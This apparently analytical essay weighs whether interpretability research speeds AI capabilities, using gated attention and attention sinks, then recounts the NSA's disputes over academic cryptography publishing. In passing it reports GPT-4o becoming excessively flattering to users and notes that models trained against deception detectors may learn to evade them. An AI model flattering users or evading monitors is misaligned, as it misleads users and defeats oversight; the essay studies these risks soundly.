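Y is the head's output, X represents the current token, and W is a set of weights learned in training. The function σ maps each value to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. When the gate is near 0, the head contributes almost nothing for that token. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

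The team compared this with more conventional ways of using extra parameters. MMLU tests general knowledge, and "experts" are subnetworks, only a few of which the model uses for each token.

| Change to the 15-billion-parameter model | Parameters added (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| More query heads | 201 | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| Four more experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.84 |
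| One gate per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| A gate on every output number | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82 |

Adding one gate per head, 1.6 million parameters in total, improved perplexity about three times as much as adding 201 or 400 million parameters in the usual ways. The gates increased running time by less than 2% and made training more stable. In one set of runs with a smaller model, the ungated version failed to train at a high learning rate, while the gated version got its best score at that rate.

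The largest gain was on long texts. The team trained models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then used a standard method to extend the models' context to 128,000. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-context test and the ungated model scored 31.7. Before the extension, they had scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens (79.8 and 79.5), so the sink did little harm within the length the models had trained on.

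It is unclear whether Qiu and colleagues needed to know about sinks to find this improvement. They reached their best design by comparing more than 30 variants, and engineers had used gates in neural networks since the 1990s. The sink appears in their paper mainly as part of the explanation. They also tested a gate that could not go below one half, so it could never switch a head off. With that gate the sink survived almost intact, with 45.1% of attention on the first token, yet perplexity still fell to 5.900, which is nearly half of the full improvement (0.126 of 0.265). The rest of the improvement came with the disappearance of the sink, but that doesn't prove the sink had been raising perplexity, and the team says it has no rigorous theory of how sinks affect performance on longer texts.

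So at this scale, researchers found the gate largely by trial and error. But diagnosis had already led to a similar design in 2023, when Yelysei Bondarenko, Markus Nagel and Tijmen Blankevoort published *Quantizable Transformers*, whose subtitle describes "helping attention heads do nothing". They used gates in language and image models of another kind and for a different purpose, to make the models cheaper to run.

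### Cheaper running and better training

Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs by storing its numbers less precisely. It works badly when a few numbers are enormous, because a coarse scale wide enough to include them has few steps left to distinguish the rest. Attention sinks tend to occur together with enormous internal values, and Bondarenko and his co-authors added gates to remove those values. In later experiments at Alibaba, adding a gate reduced the average size of the largest internal values from 1,053 to 94. An engineer who only measured accuracy might never look for these values, since the full-precision model works well with them. Quantisation is therefore a better example than H3 of why studying a model's internals is useful.

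Interpretability findings can also suggest how to train models. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training explores only 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and found in experiments that three of these account for the formation of an induction head. The time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the text's length. If that also held for large models, a developer could make induction heads form sooner by starting training on short texts, since halving the length would cut the time to a quarter. But the developer could also find a good schedule of text lengths without this result, by trying several.

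A more ambitious idea is to train a model on what an interpretability tool detects inside it. If a detector could tell when a model was guessing, a developer could penalise confident guesses. A developer could also select training documents by the internal features they strengthen. How much this improved capabilities would depend on what other checks were available. For code or mathematics, a developer can run the program or check the proof, so an internal signal adds little. It could add a lot where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one, as with advice or long research reports. A detector built for safety could then have the serious side effect of making models more capable.

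Hobbhahn and Chan's worry about training against tests for deception applies here too, since the model may learn to evade the detector instead of dropping the behaviour. A company that relies on its detectors for safety therefore has a reason not to train against them, but a company that only wants better answers may not care.

### Potts and the sceptics

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts argues that interpretability research already has a good record of improving models. His earliest example is from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found an image classifier that beat the state of the art by using a new method for explaining a network's decisions. He also cites induction heads, methods for steering language models from the inside, and extra "register" tokens that improved image transformers. He thinks all major innovations come from extensive analysis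 of how networks learn and behave.

A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study*, evidently Chan, makes the opposing claim. The commenter accepts that capability papers have credited interpretability but says that, as far as they know, "no real capabilities advances have occurred" as a result, especially none that persisted as models grew. They refer to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's phrase for the observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs with human knowledge built in.

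Part of this disagreement is about how to define interpretability. Potts counts any study of a network's behaviour, including informal investigations by engineers when training goes wrong. On that definition he is probably right, since it is hard to think of an improvement that nobody analysed. But the definition also makes his conclusion less relevant to publication norms. If much of the useful analysis is done by engineers who are already trying to improve models, withholding every paper by interpretability researchers would slow capability progress only to the extent that it depended on those papers.

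The evidence has changed a little since 2023. Gated attention is a simple change, not the kind of elaborate structure the bitter lesson warns about, and the Qwen team tested it on up to 3.5 trillion training tokens. In a 28-layer model, its perplexity advantage fell from 0.095 to 0.050 as the training data grew from 400 billion to 3.5 trillion tokens. In a 48-layer model, the advantage rose from 0.133 to 0.262 between 400 billion and 1 trillion tokens. The other training settings also changed, so these results don't settle whether the benefit lasts as models grow, but gating still helped both models at the larger token counts. The study of attention sinks was only part of why the search for the gate succeeded, so the 2023 claim needs to be softened but not reversed.

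The same comment adds that a single success could still have a very large effect. This explains how its apparent author could dismiss H3 as weak evidence and also co-write a proposal for caution about rare findings.

Another participant thought that capabilities must gain more than alignment from any given insight, because capabilities are easier and more people work on them. Someone questioned the first reason, replying that each new solution is worth little when a problem has many, whereas one workable approach to a very hard problem may be worth a great deal. This fits H3 well, because engineers had other ways to get a good hybrid, so the finding was worth little to them. But the argument supports publishing only if the finding contributes to alignment.

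In August 2025, Potts considered the criticism about safety the hardest to answer, and he had no success story to point to. He gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely flattering to its users. As far as the public knew, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and standing instructions, without any insight into its internal mechanisms.

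### What changed by December 2026

Interpretability can do more for safety now. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team no longer focuses mainly on fully explaining a network's mechanisms, because that has proved difficult. The team has had more success turning internal activity into readable text, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of Anthropic's monitors for models in use. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. It also wants to catch misbehaviour during training and predict how training will change a model's alignment.

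Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Smith, Nanda and six others, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to working on problems whose solution would directly help AI go well, and testing their progress empirically.

These changes probably reduce the risk Bushnaq described, in which researchers understand language models well enough to design far better ones. Two of the main teams have put less effort into that understanding, partly because it is so hard to get. But Lindsey also lists basic research on how models think and generalise, and a good theory of generalisation would interest anyone who trains models.

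A single insight may also matter more than it used to. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the induction-head paper, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time, and that outsiders usually overestimate the figure. A paper can share an algorithm but not the computing power to train a model, so if better algorithms account for most of the progress, papers could reveal more of what makes a model strong.

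This doesn't mean that interpretability caused much of the progress. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably in part because people need it to test ideas. Also, the faster algorithms improve, the less time any one saving gains. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third every year (a made-up rate). A 20% saving, like the one the Hyena paper reports, then brings results forward by ln(1.25)/ln(3) ≈ 0.2 years, or about eleven weeks. The tenfold saving that Hobbhahn and Chan feared from a breakthrough on superposition would bring them forward by about two years. If progress were sixfold a year instead, the same savings would bring results forward by about six weeks and fifteen months. So a finding on the scale of Hyena hardly justifies an elaborate system of secrecy, but a tenfold saving might.

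Interpretability could also affect the pace of development if laboratories agreed to limits on their models. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that makes it a useful assistant. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A more efficient architecture would bring a laboratory to the limit sooner, and a better monitor would help it qualify to go past. Even a purely defensive finding could therefore lead to stronger models earlier, though the laboratory would at least be better able to monitor them.

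### Which findings carry the most risk

Based on the cases, it seems useful to sort findings by what an engineer would do in response to them. The ratings below are judgements based on a few examples, and the last two are the least certain.

| Type of finding | Example | Likely capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Another instance of a known mechanism | Induction heads in one more model | Very low |
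| A tool for reading internal concepts | The improved lens that Anthropic released in October 2026 | Low, unless developers train on its readings |
| An account of how models perform a skill | The original work on induction heads | Usually low, but it can supply cheap tests for new designs |
| A diagnosis of waste or failure in an architecture | Attention sinks and enormous internal values | Moderate, occasionally large |
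| A theory of how training produces a skill | The link between text length and induction heads | Uncertain, possibly moderate |
| A general account of how networks store or compute information | A solution to superposition | Uncertain, possibly very large |

A diagnosis ranks high among findings that could make models more capable because it identifies the part to change. Once engineers know that attention heads put excess attention on the first token because the shares must add up to 100%, they can think of several remedies, including a gate, a different formula for the shares and a spare token to absorb the surplus, all of which researchers have tried. By contrast, engineers can't work out what to build just from knowing that a head completes repeated patterns.

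One participant in the forum discussion would instead sort research by its purpose. They thought Anthropic's exploratory work on transformers had mostly helped capabilities because it was open-ended, whereas narrow studies of models' values would mostly help alignment. Someone objected that open-ended work is more likely to reveal problems nobody knew to look for. A stated purpose is also hard to check, since researchers could describe the study of attention sinks as work on efficiency or on reliability to suit a funder.

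The alarm for idle attention heads is still safer to publish than the explanation under both methods of sorting. Early exploratory work is harder to sort. In March 2022, less than ten months before H3 appeared, a reviewer would reasonably have read the induction-head paper as a description of how transformers copy text and rated its capability gain as low.

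## The NSA's dispute with academic cryptographers and the voluntary review that followed

NSA reviewers missed the importance of a piece of research in much the same way in the 1970s. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at American universities, sent the agency a grant proposal by Ronald Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the agency approved it. Rivest used the money to develop RSA, the public-key system that he, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced in April 1977. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring and later protected most encrypted internet traffic. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford University's magazine, quotes an internal NSA history whose author complained that Rivest's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

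Over the next five years, officials tried to control academic cryptography through patents, research grants and a proposed law. They ended up with a voluntary scheme in which authors could send their papers to the NSA for review. The scheme is a useful precedent for the review that Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal would need.

### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer pointed out that federal arms export rules covered encryption, and he thought the IEEE and its authors might face prosecution. He listed the journal issues he had in mind, the ones with Hellman's articles. "These modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect," he wrote.

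Meyer, a member of the IEEE, gave only his home address in the letter. Two reporters from the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied any part in the letter, and in 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

The letter had an effect anyway. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* reports that MIT's lawyers advised Rivest to stop mailing out preprints about RSA, and that he stopped for a time. Hellman wrote to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, to ask whether he could go on publishing. He conceded that secrecy about ciphers had been very useful in the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed encryption too. He also said that he had once tried to find out which topics the NSA wanted him to avoid, but its staff would not tell him, which left even a willing researcher with no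 way to cooperate.

Three days before the symposium, Schwartz replied that he considered publication legal, though at least one person disagreed. As Hellman remembers it, Schwartz added that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Schwartz also advised against letting two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own work, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. On 10 October 1977 the students stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks, and the government took no action.

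### Two secrecy orders

The government had much stronger legal power over people who applied for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order if the head of a defence agency believes that disclosing an invention would harm national security. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) found that no court had ever reviewed whether such an order was justified.

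In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later, the Patent Office told Davida that he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The office did not say why, how long the order would last or whether he could appeal. The NSF supported the research and encouraged the people it funded to publish.

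After protests and widespread press coverage, the government withdrew the order in June 1978. *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (Bremer, 1978) describes the episode from the patent side. The applicants never used the formal procedure for challenging an order. The university administration's contacts apparently got this one lifted, and an inventor without a university's support might have waited much longer.

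Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who had become the NSA's director in the summer of 1977, called the order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had asked for it although the material had already appeared in the open literature. He arranged for senior staff to review all such requests. He still thought that talk of academic freedom was unfair to the agency, because an inventor who seeks a patent intends to share the invention only for profit. But the House committee pointed out that Goodyear, the tyre company, had applied for patents on a way to dispose of toxic waste and planned to give them to the public.

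Another difficult case came up almost immediately under the new review. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle planned to sell an inexpensive voice scrambler they had designed. It used spread spectrum, a technique that spreads a radio signal over a wide range of frequencies. A second internal history, quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), describes the agency's debate over requesting a secrecy order. The research directorate and the staff responsible for protecting American communications both opposed one. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, argued that it was too late for secrecy because so many unclassified spread spectrum systems were already public. The operations directorate disagreed and considered the device potentially dangerous. Inman chose to "err on the side of national security" and requested the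 order. The government withdrew it in October 1978, after further protests.

The senior reviewers had the necessary expertise but disagreed, so the result depended on what the director did when he was unsure. Restricting when in doubt makes sense if a mistaken restriction does little harm, but this one helped turn an obscure gadget into a public controversy about censorship. An AI laboratory whose safety staff and engineers disagreed about an interpretability paper would also need a rule for doubtful cases, and that rule could matter more than who sat on the committee.

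The NSA used secrecy orders less after this. Inman testified in March 1980 that the agency had rescinded 62 orders in one recent year and had seven left in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

### Inman's case for restraint

In 1978 Inman became the first NSA director to give a press interview, speaking to *Science*. In January 1979 he set out the agency's position in a speech to an association of military communications specialists. The House Committee on Government Operations reprinted much of the speech.

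The NSA feared for its codebreaking and for American codes because academics might independently discover what it already knew. They might repeat some of its secret successes against foreign ciphers or find principles it had used in American equipment.

A common argument for openness is that researchers should publish the weaknesses they find so that users can protect themselves. The NSA feared publication for the same reason, since some of those users were governments it was spying on, and better protection would make their codes harder to break.

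The age of its equipment added to the agency's fear for American codes. According to Wallerstein, some of its machines dated from shortly after the Second World War, and it was working on codes and machines that would stay in use until 2030. The agency kept old machines in use by modifying them gradually, and a sudden advance in public knowledge could make that impossible.

Inman said that stopping private work on cryptography would be "a disservice to everyone", and that such work could benefit both the government and the public. He wanted any government restrictions on publication inside the United States to cover only a small core of critical information, under criteria as clear as secrecy allowed. Under his proposal, the government would have to prove its case, get a court's approval, and compensate anyone who lost money. The Invention Secrecy Act gave inventors much less protection than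 this.

But Inman was also asking for new powers. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, recounts that while others feared the government had too much control over private cryptography, Inman said his concern was that it had "too little". He told *Science* that the NSA would like authority similar to what the Atomic Energy Act gave the government over nuclear secrets. That law covered information about nuclear weapons even if a private citizen had worked it out without government help.

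In March 1980 Inman told a House subcommittee that the government or its collaborators had already examined everything academics had come up with so far, usually some years earlier. (British government cryptographers had discovered public-key cryptography in secret.) His staff worried more about what these bright people might do in ten years' time. He admitted that policing ideas would be extraordinarily difficult, and he thought no system would work without the researchers' agreement.

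Outsiders could not check the most important part of Inman's case. He said publication in the United States had already caused the country to lose vital information, and that the House intelligence committee had seen documented instances, but he could not describe them in public. He may well have been right, but a few losses would not establish how many papers were dangerous or how much intelligence the country would save by delaying them.

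Much later, Inman said the damage had been smaller than he had feared. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that demand for encryption outside governments was low at first, so less foreign traffic became unreadable than the agency had projected. These are one man's recollections after more than thirty years, but he had no obvious reason to play down a danger he had once warned about. Speaking after spies had stolen parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter jet, he also said that if he were deciding again, he would be more interested in how quickly the academics could supply systems to protect American companies.

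### Why the NSA did not get a law

An internal panel told Inman he could do nothing, seek new legislation, or try something less, such as voluntary cooperation by companies and academics. The panel thought the damage was already too serious to do nothing. Inman seems to have tried legislation next, with a bill modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but the NSA's historian described it as "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free American companies from the Pentagon's trade restrictions, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that might limit academic freedom.

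In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The general counsels of the NSA and the Defense Department disagreed. No court settled the question during the dispute, but the opinion made a prosecution like the one Meyer had threatened seem unlikely to succeed.

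Hellman also said that if the law stopped researchers from publishing, they would "give 100 talks before they submit it for publication". Hundreds of people might already know what was in a manuscript by the time the NSA saw it.

### The grant dispute

Researchers who needed public money were easier to influence. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. The NSF's staff replied that they had looked into this almost two years earlier and that no such directive applied to research, but they agreed to send the NSA proposals on cryptography for technical comment. Three weeks later Cecil Corry, one of the visitors, thanked them for being willing to consider the proposals' security implications. John Pasta, who ran the NSF division concerned, told his superiors that he had not agreed to do this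 and did not feel qualified to do it.

In 1978 the NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, proposed that the NSA fund some unclassified university research itself, perhaps $2–3 million worth, so that the NSF could leave sensitive topics to the NSA. Inman found the idea "most attractive".

In August 1980 an NSF official phoned Adleman and told him that the foundation would not fund parts of his latest proposal. When Adleman asked why, the official called it an "interagency matter". The next day Inman phoned and offered to have the NSA pay for the work. Adleman didn't want the agency's money. He wondered what would happen if the NSA decided to classify his results and he refused, and he expected to have no fair way to contest the decision. Rivest was shocked that the agency was interested in Adleman's research, because it was about what makes a computation hard or easy, one of the most basic questions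 in computer science.

Inman told *Science* that the NSA was starting to fund research and that proposals by Adleman and Rivest had looked like good ones to fund first. But Wallerstein reports that Inman had written to the NSF about both proposals that summer, and that the NSA had decided that publishing their probable results would seriously harm national security. Both explanations could be true, but the second gave Adleman much more reason to worry about classification.

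The NSF eventually funded both men. Adleman's award, in December 1980, came with a new condition that he notify the NSF immediately of any results that might require classification and give it the chance to review them before he showed them to others. He would then have to wait up to 60 days for a decision. If the government classified the results, he would have to help secure all his notes and papers.

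MIT, where Rivest worked, rejected this wording because it conflicted with the institute's policy. MIT also considered it unnecessary, since it already sent the NSA all its cryptography results when it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides negotiated a different text, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter.

The disagreement was mainly about timing. MIT's practice let the NSA read everything, but other experts would have the paper by the time the agency could object. The NSF's clause let the government object before then, but it depended on the researcher noticing that a result might be sensitive, and a researcher without a security clearance could only guess what the NSA wanted to protect. In April 1982 President Reagan signed an order on classified information that also left the grant holder to judge first whether a result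 was sensitive.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

By then, a committee had designed a different kind of review. The American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, had set up the Public Cryptography Study Group after the row over Davida's device, and the NSF paid for it. It first met in March 1980. It had nine members:

- Werner Baum of Florida State University, the chairman, who had been chancellor at Milwaukee when Davida received his secrecy order;
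- Ira Michael Heyman, a law professor and the incoming chancellor of the University of California at Berkeley, who was co-chairman;
- Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel;
- Davida himself, for the IEEE's Computer Society;
- Jonathan Knight of the American Association of University Professors;
- one representative each from the IEEE, the Association for Computing Machinery, the American Mathematical Society and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics.

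Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who attended as an observer, complained that few of them knew anything about cryptology and that some were or had been consultants to the NSA. He compared it to asking biologists to assess research in physics.

None of the members had security clearance for the work. Since the agency could not show them the evidence, Schwartz suggested that they provisionally accept that private cryptography could endanger national security in some circumstances. In May 1980 they voted 7–1 to consider a system of prior restraint, in which the government could stop a publication before it appeared, and to decide later whether they wanted one. The House Committee on Government Operations objected that the members had taken "unnameable threats" on faith. It also found that by mid-September nobody had given them the Justice Department's opinion, though the government had held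 it for more than two years.

The group that proposed the voluntary review first considered requiring all authors to submit their cryptography papers to the NSA. It rejected this partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was needed, and partly because it expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. Voluntary review seems a reasonable way to handle evidence that outsiders can't see, since it let the NSA make its case without giving it power that nobody outside the agency could check. A draft from the autumn of 1980 was stricter than the final version. It would have had a committee advise the NSA's director on whether the government should try to block a paper whose author would not give way.

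The group approved a two-year trial in January 1981. A paper would go through these steps:

1. After consulting the technical societies, the NSA would say which areas of research it wanted to review.
2. It would invite authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts at the same time as they sent them to a journal.
3. It would return each manuscript promptly, with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and would explain these "to the extent feasible".
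4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five people with high-level security clearance. The NSA's director would appoint two of them and the president's science adviser the other three.
5. Neither the author nor the journal had to take part or follow the agency's advice.

The author sent the paper to the journal and the NSA at the same time, so a quick review caused no delay. But the agency had to accept that editors and referees would have copies before it finished its review.

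The promise of an explanation was hardest to keep for the most sensitive papers. If an academic had discovered a method the NSA was already using to read another country's messages, its reviewers could not have explained their objection without revealing the secret. Even an unexplained objection would have suggested to the author that the method worked. Inman had described the same difficulty with grants, where he could not easily tell the NSF that a project would waste money by repeating secret government research. An AI company would face a similar problem if it asked the team with the idle attention heads not to publish because the company's own engineers were already using the redesign.

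The appeal panel partly addressed this. Most of its members would come from outside the NSA, and they could examine classified evidence that the author could not. But according to Landau, the panel's decisions did not bind the NSA, and authors remained free to publish regardless. The panel would mainly have helped authors who wanted to act responsibly but did not trust the agency's judgement.

### Davida's dissent

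Davida was the only member to reject the scheme, and he wrote a minority report opposing any restraints. He thought nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He had told the House subcommittee that microprocessors let people turn almost abstract ideas into machines overnight. If so, even a narrow rule about applications would soon cover the mathematics behind them.

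He also doubted that the NSA's efforts to control publication were legal, citing the Justice Department's opinion. He expected that withholding results would damage the direction and quality of research, and he argued that the public would benefit far more from open cryptography than the NSA would lose. He thought the agency should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

Davida thought a voluntary system could be the first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA could use the group's report to argue for government controls. No compulsory system followed, at least in the 1980s, and in 1989 the agency still described its review as voluntary. But one of the later cases suggests he was right that the arrangement could put pressure on people who were formally free to refuse.

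In July 1981 a panel advising the NSF on mathematics and computer science also criticized the scheme, calling it "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to harm American research. The panel thought many areas of basic research threatened national security as much as cryptography did, and that cryptography was different only because a single agency had controlled it for nearly thirty years.

### The first 46 papers

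By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It judged that two had implications for national security, and the parties settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Landau gives a total of 35 and says the agency suggested "minor changes" to two.

The professional societies gave the scheme only limited help. The American Mathematical Society relayed the NSA's requests without endorsing them. The Association for Computing Machinery encouraged authors to submit their papers to the agency but did not ask whether they had.

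The NSA was not entirely satisfied with the arrangement. Its two main complaints were that it set a precedent and that it was risky to review a paper for security while a journal was reviewing it for publication. The agency most feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one that reported a radical breakthrough, might slip through and do serious damage. It expected the danger to increase as companies took an interest in cryptography and more researchers entered the field.

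On the most favourable reading, two papers in 46 is what a good review process should find. Nearly all the research was harmless, so nearly all authors quickly heard that they could publish, and the agency and the authors dealt with the exceptions without a public fight. This was a great improvement on the secrecy orders of 1978.

The scheme could have produced the same numbers even if it made almost no difference. Authors chose whether to submit, and those who expected an objection, or opposed review on principle, had the most reason not to. The agency may have let some sensitive papers pass because an objection would have confirmed their importance. Some researchers may have moved to safer topics and never written the papers the NSA would have stopped.

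In a field this small, the 46 papers reviewed in roughly eighteen months would be about a third of the total, or somewhat more. To find out what it had missed, the agency could have read the rest and counted the papers it would have objected to. Finding hardly any would mean that it had raised few objections because the field was harmless, while finding many would mean that the scheme had covered the wrong papers.

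Forty-six papers are also too few to show much about how the scheme would handle a major discovery. If one paper in a hundred contained such a discovery, a random set of 46 would include none about 63% of the time (0.99⁴⁶ ≈ 0.63). Two papers that might have qualified, on public-key cryptography and RSA, came out before the scheme existed. The NSA had even approved the grant behind RSA, so it is unclear whether its reviewers would have recognised the next major discovery.

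### How the scheme faded

The review lasted well beyond its two-year trial. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) quotes a spokeswoman as saying that the NSA approved about 93% of the papers it received. That implies it objected to about 7%, compared with 4% in the first batch, but the difference could easily be chance because the first batch drew only two objections.

Inman recalled that the system ran for about a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography grew so rapidly. It had suited a small field in which most people worked together. As companies came to need encryption for their computers, many more people had reason to study it, including some with no connection to the universities and societies that had agreed to the trial.

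The NSA could also influence research through funding. It made its first unclassified research grant in the 1982 financial year, and the Office of Naval Research promised to coordinate its own grants with the agency. Funding agencies often don't have to explain why they reject a proposal, so outsiders could rarely tell whether the NSA had intervened. The agency's influence over technical standards and export controls made many researchers distrust it.

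### A secrecy order on a zero-knowledge proof

Two later episodes show how much the voluntary scheme left uncovered. The first began in 1986, when Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Shamir, then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, applied for an American patent on a way for people to prove their identity. Their method used a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A shop could check that a customer's card contained the right secret number without learning anything it could use to impersonate the customer.

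In a simple version, everyone knows a large number n, the product of two secret primes, and a number v that belongs to the cardholder. The card contains a secret number s whose square leaves the remainder v when divided by n. The card picks a random number r and sends the shop the remainder of r² divided by n. The shop then asks at random for either r or r × s, and squares the answer to check it.

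With small numbers, n could be 77 and s could be 10, so v would be 23, the remainder when 10² is divided by 77. If the card picks r = 6, it sends 36. If the shop then asks for r × s, the card sends 60, and the shop checks that 60² and 36 × 23 both leave a remainder of 58 when divided by 77. An impostor who doesn't know s can prepare for a request for r or for r × s, but not both, and so fails half the time. The impostor's chance of passing twenty rounds is about one in a million. The shop learns nothing about s, because it sees either r or r × s in each round, never both, and r is different each time.

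On 6 January 1987, three days before the government's six-month deadline, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request, according to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. But the inventors had already presented the work at universities and conferences in America, Europe and Israel in the summer of 1986. *Moths to the Flame* describes how Shamir then had to write to his colleagues, telling them to destroy their copies of the paper and warn everyone involved. The penalties were the same as those Davida had faced nine years earlier.

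The inventors asked for relief and got it with "intervention from powerful sources", as Landau writes in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*. As in Davida's case, influential friends seem to have mattered more than any regular appeal.

The Army had repeated the mistake Inman admitted in 1978, when the NSA tried to keep secret something already public. Inman's board of senior staff could stop the NSA from making it again, but had no authority over the Army. The Study Group's scheme didn't help either, because it covered only papers and the NSA, and this was a patent application read by another part of the government. An agreement with one reviewer protects researchers only if other officials with the power to restrict them respect it.

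### Merkle's cipher paper

The second episode involved Merkle, one of the students who had stood silently beside Hellman at Cornell. By 1989 he worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where he had written the paper "A Software Encryption Function". The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's approved cipher for unclassified data, ran quickly on special chips but slowly as ordinary software. Merkle estimated that an equally secure cipher designed for software could be five to ten times as fast. He used larger lookup tables than DES and made each lookup depend on the one before, which adds almost no time on a processor that runs instructions one at a time. On a Sun workstation his design encrypted 4 to 8 million bits per second. Anyone with a decent computer could then have strong encryption without buying extra equipment.

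Xerox showed the paper to government officials while seeking a licence to export a program. Its executives told Markoff that the NSA had reviewed the paper and preferred that it not be published. The agency's spokeswoman said the NSA had no record of a review. Xerox decided not to publish the paper.

John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, had obtained a copy. On 13 July 1989 he posted the whole paper on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that reached more than 8,000 sites. His post, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989), also offered printed copies for $10 each, because the export rules did not apply to material that anyone could buy. He had broken no law, and Xerox said it would not sue him. Merkle, however, sent the sites a short letter saying he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

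People gave conflicting accounts of Xerox's decision. Gilmore said that the NSA, a major customer of one part of the company, had threatened to take its business elsewhere. William Spencer, Xerox's vice president for research, called it a business decision unrelated to pressure from the agency. If Gilmore was right, the review was voluntary only formally, because Xerox had an important customer to please. But even on Spencer's account, Merkle could not decide for himself whether to publish. The Study Group had left authors free to ignore the NSA, but it had not considered what would happen when an author's employer preferred to cooperate.

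The episode also bore out the NSA's complaint about simultaneous review. Merkle had given the paper to several colleagues for comment earlier that year, and one of them, unhappy that the agency had restricted it, passed a copy to Gilmore. According to Gilmore, Xerox had been distributing the paper without conditions for several months before the NSA heard of it. Even if the agency had objected immediately, it could have kept the paper secret only if everyone with a copy cooperated.

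## How soon others find what is kept secret

Merkle's paper became public because somebody with a copy posted it. Other people can also discover a secret independently, and no agreement among those who hold it can prevent that. The private period, which is the time between a discovery and its first rediscovery, leak or publication, has ranged from a few days to about sixteen years, depending on what the secret was and how many people were looking for it.

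### Two secrets from the 1970s

In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote an internal paper showing that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, but he had no practical method. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found one nearly the same as RSA, and two months later Malcolm Williamson found one nearly the same as Diffie and Hellman's. GCHQ made this work public in December 1997.

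By then academics had known all of it for twenty years. In the autumn of 1974, while a student at Berkeley, Merkle had thought of a way for two people to agree on a secret key in public.

| Idea | Found in secret | Found again by outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages without a shared key | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974 | Nearly 5 years |
| A practical method based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 3½ years |
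| A practical method based on powers of numbers | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Over 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, about 1990 | About 16 years |

People found a practical method much faster once somebody told them what to look for. Cocks recalled finding one in less than an evening after a colleague described Ellis's idea to him. Diffie and Hellman explained in a 1976 paper what a public-key cipher should do but gave no complete example, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had one about five months later.

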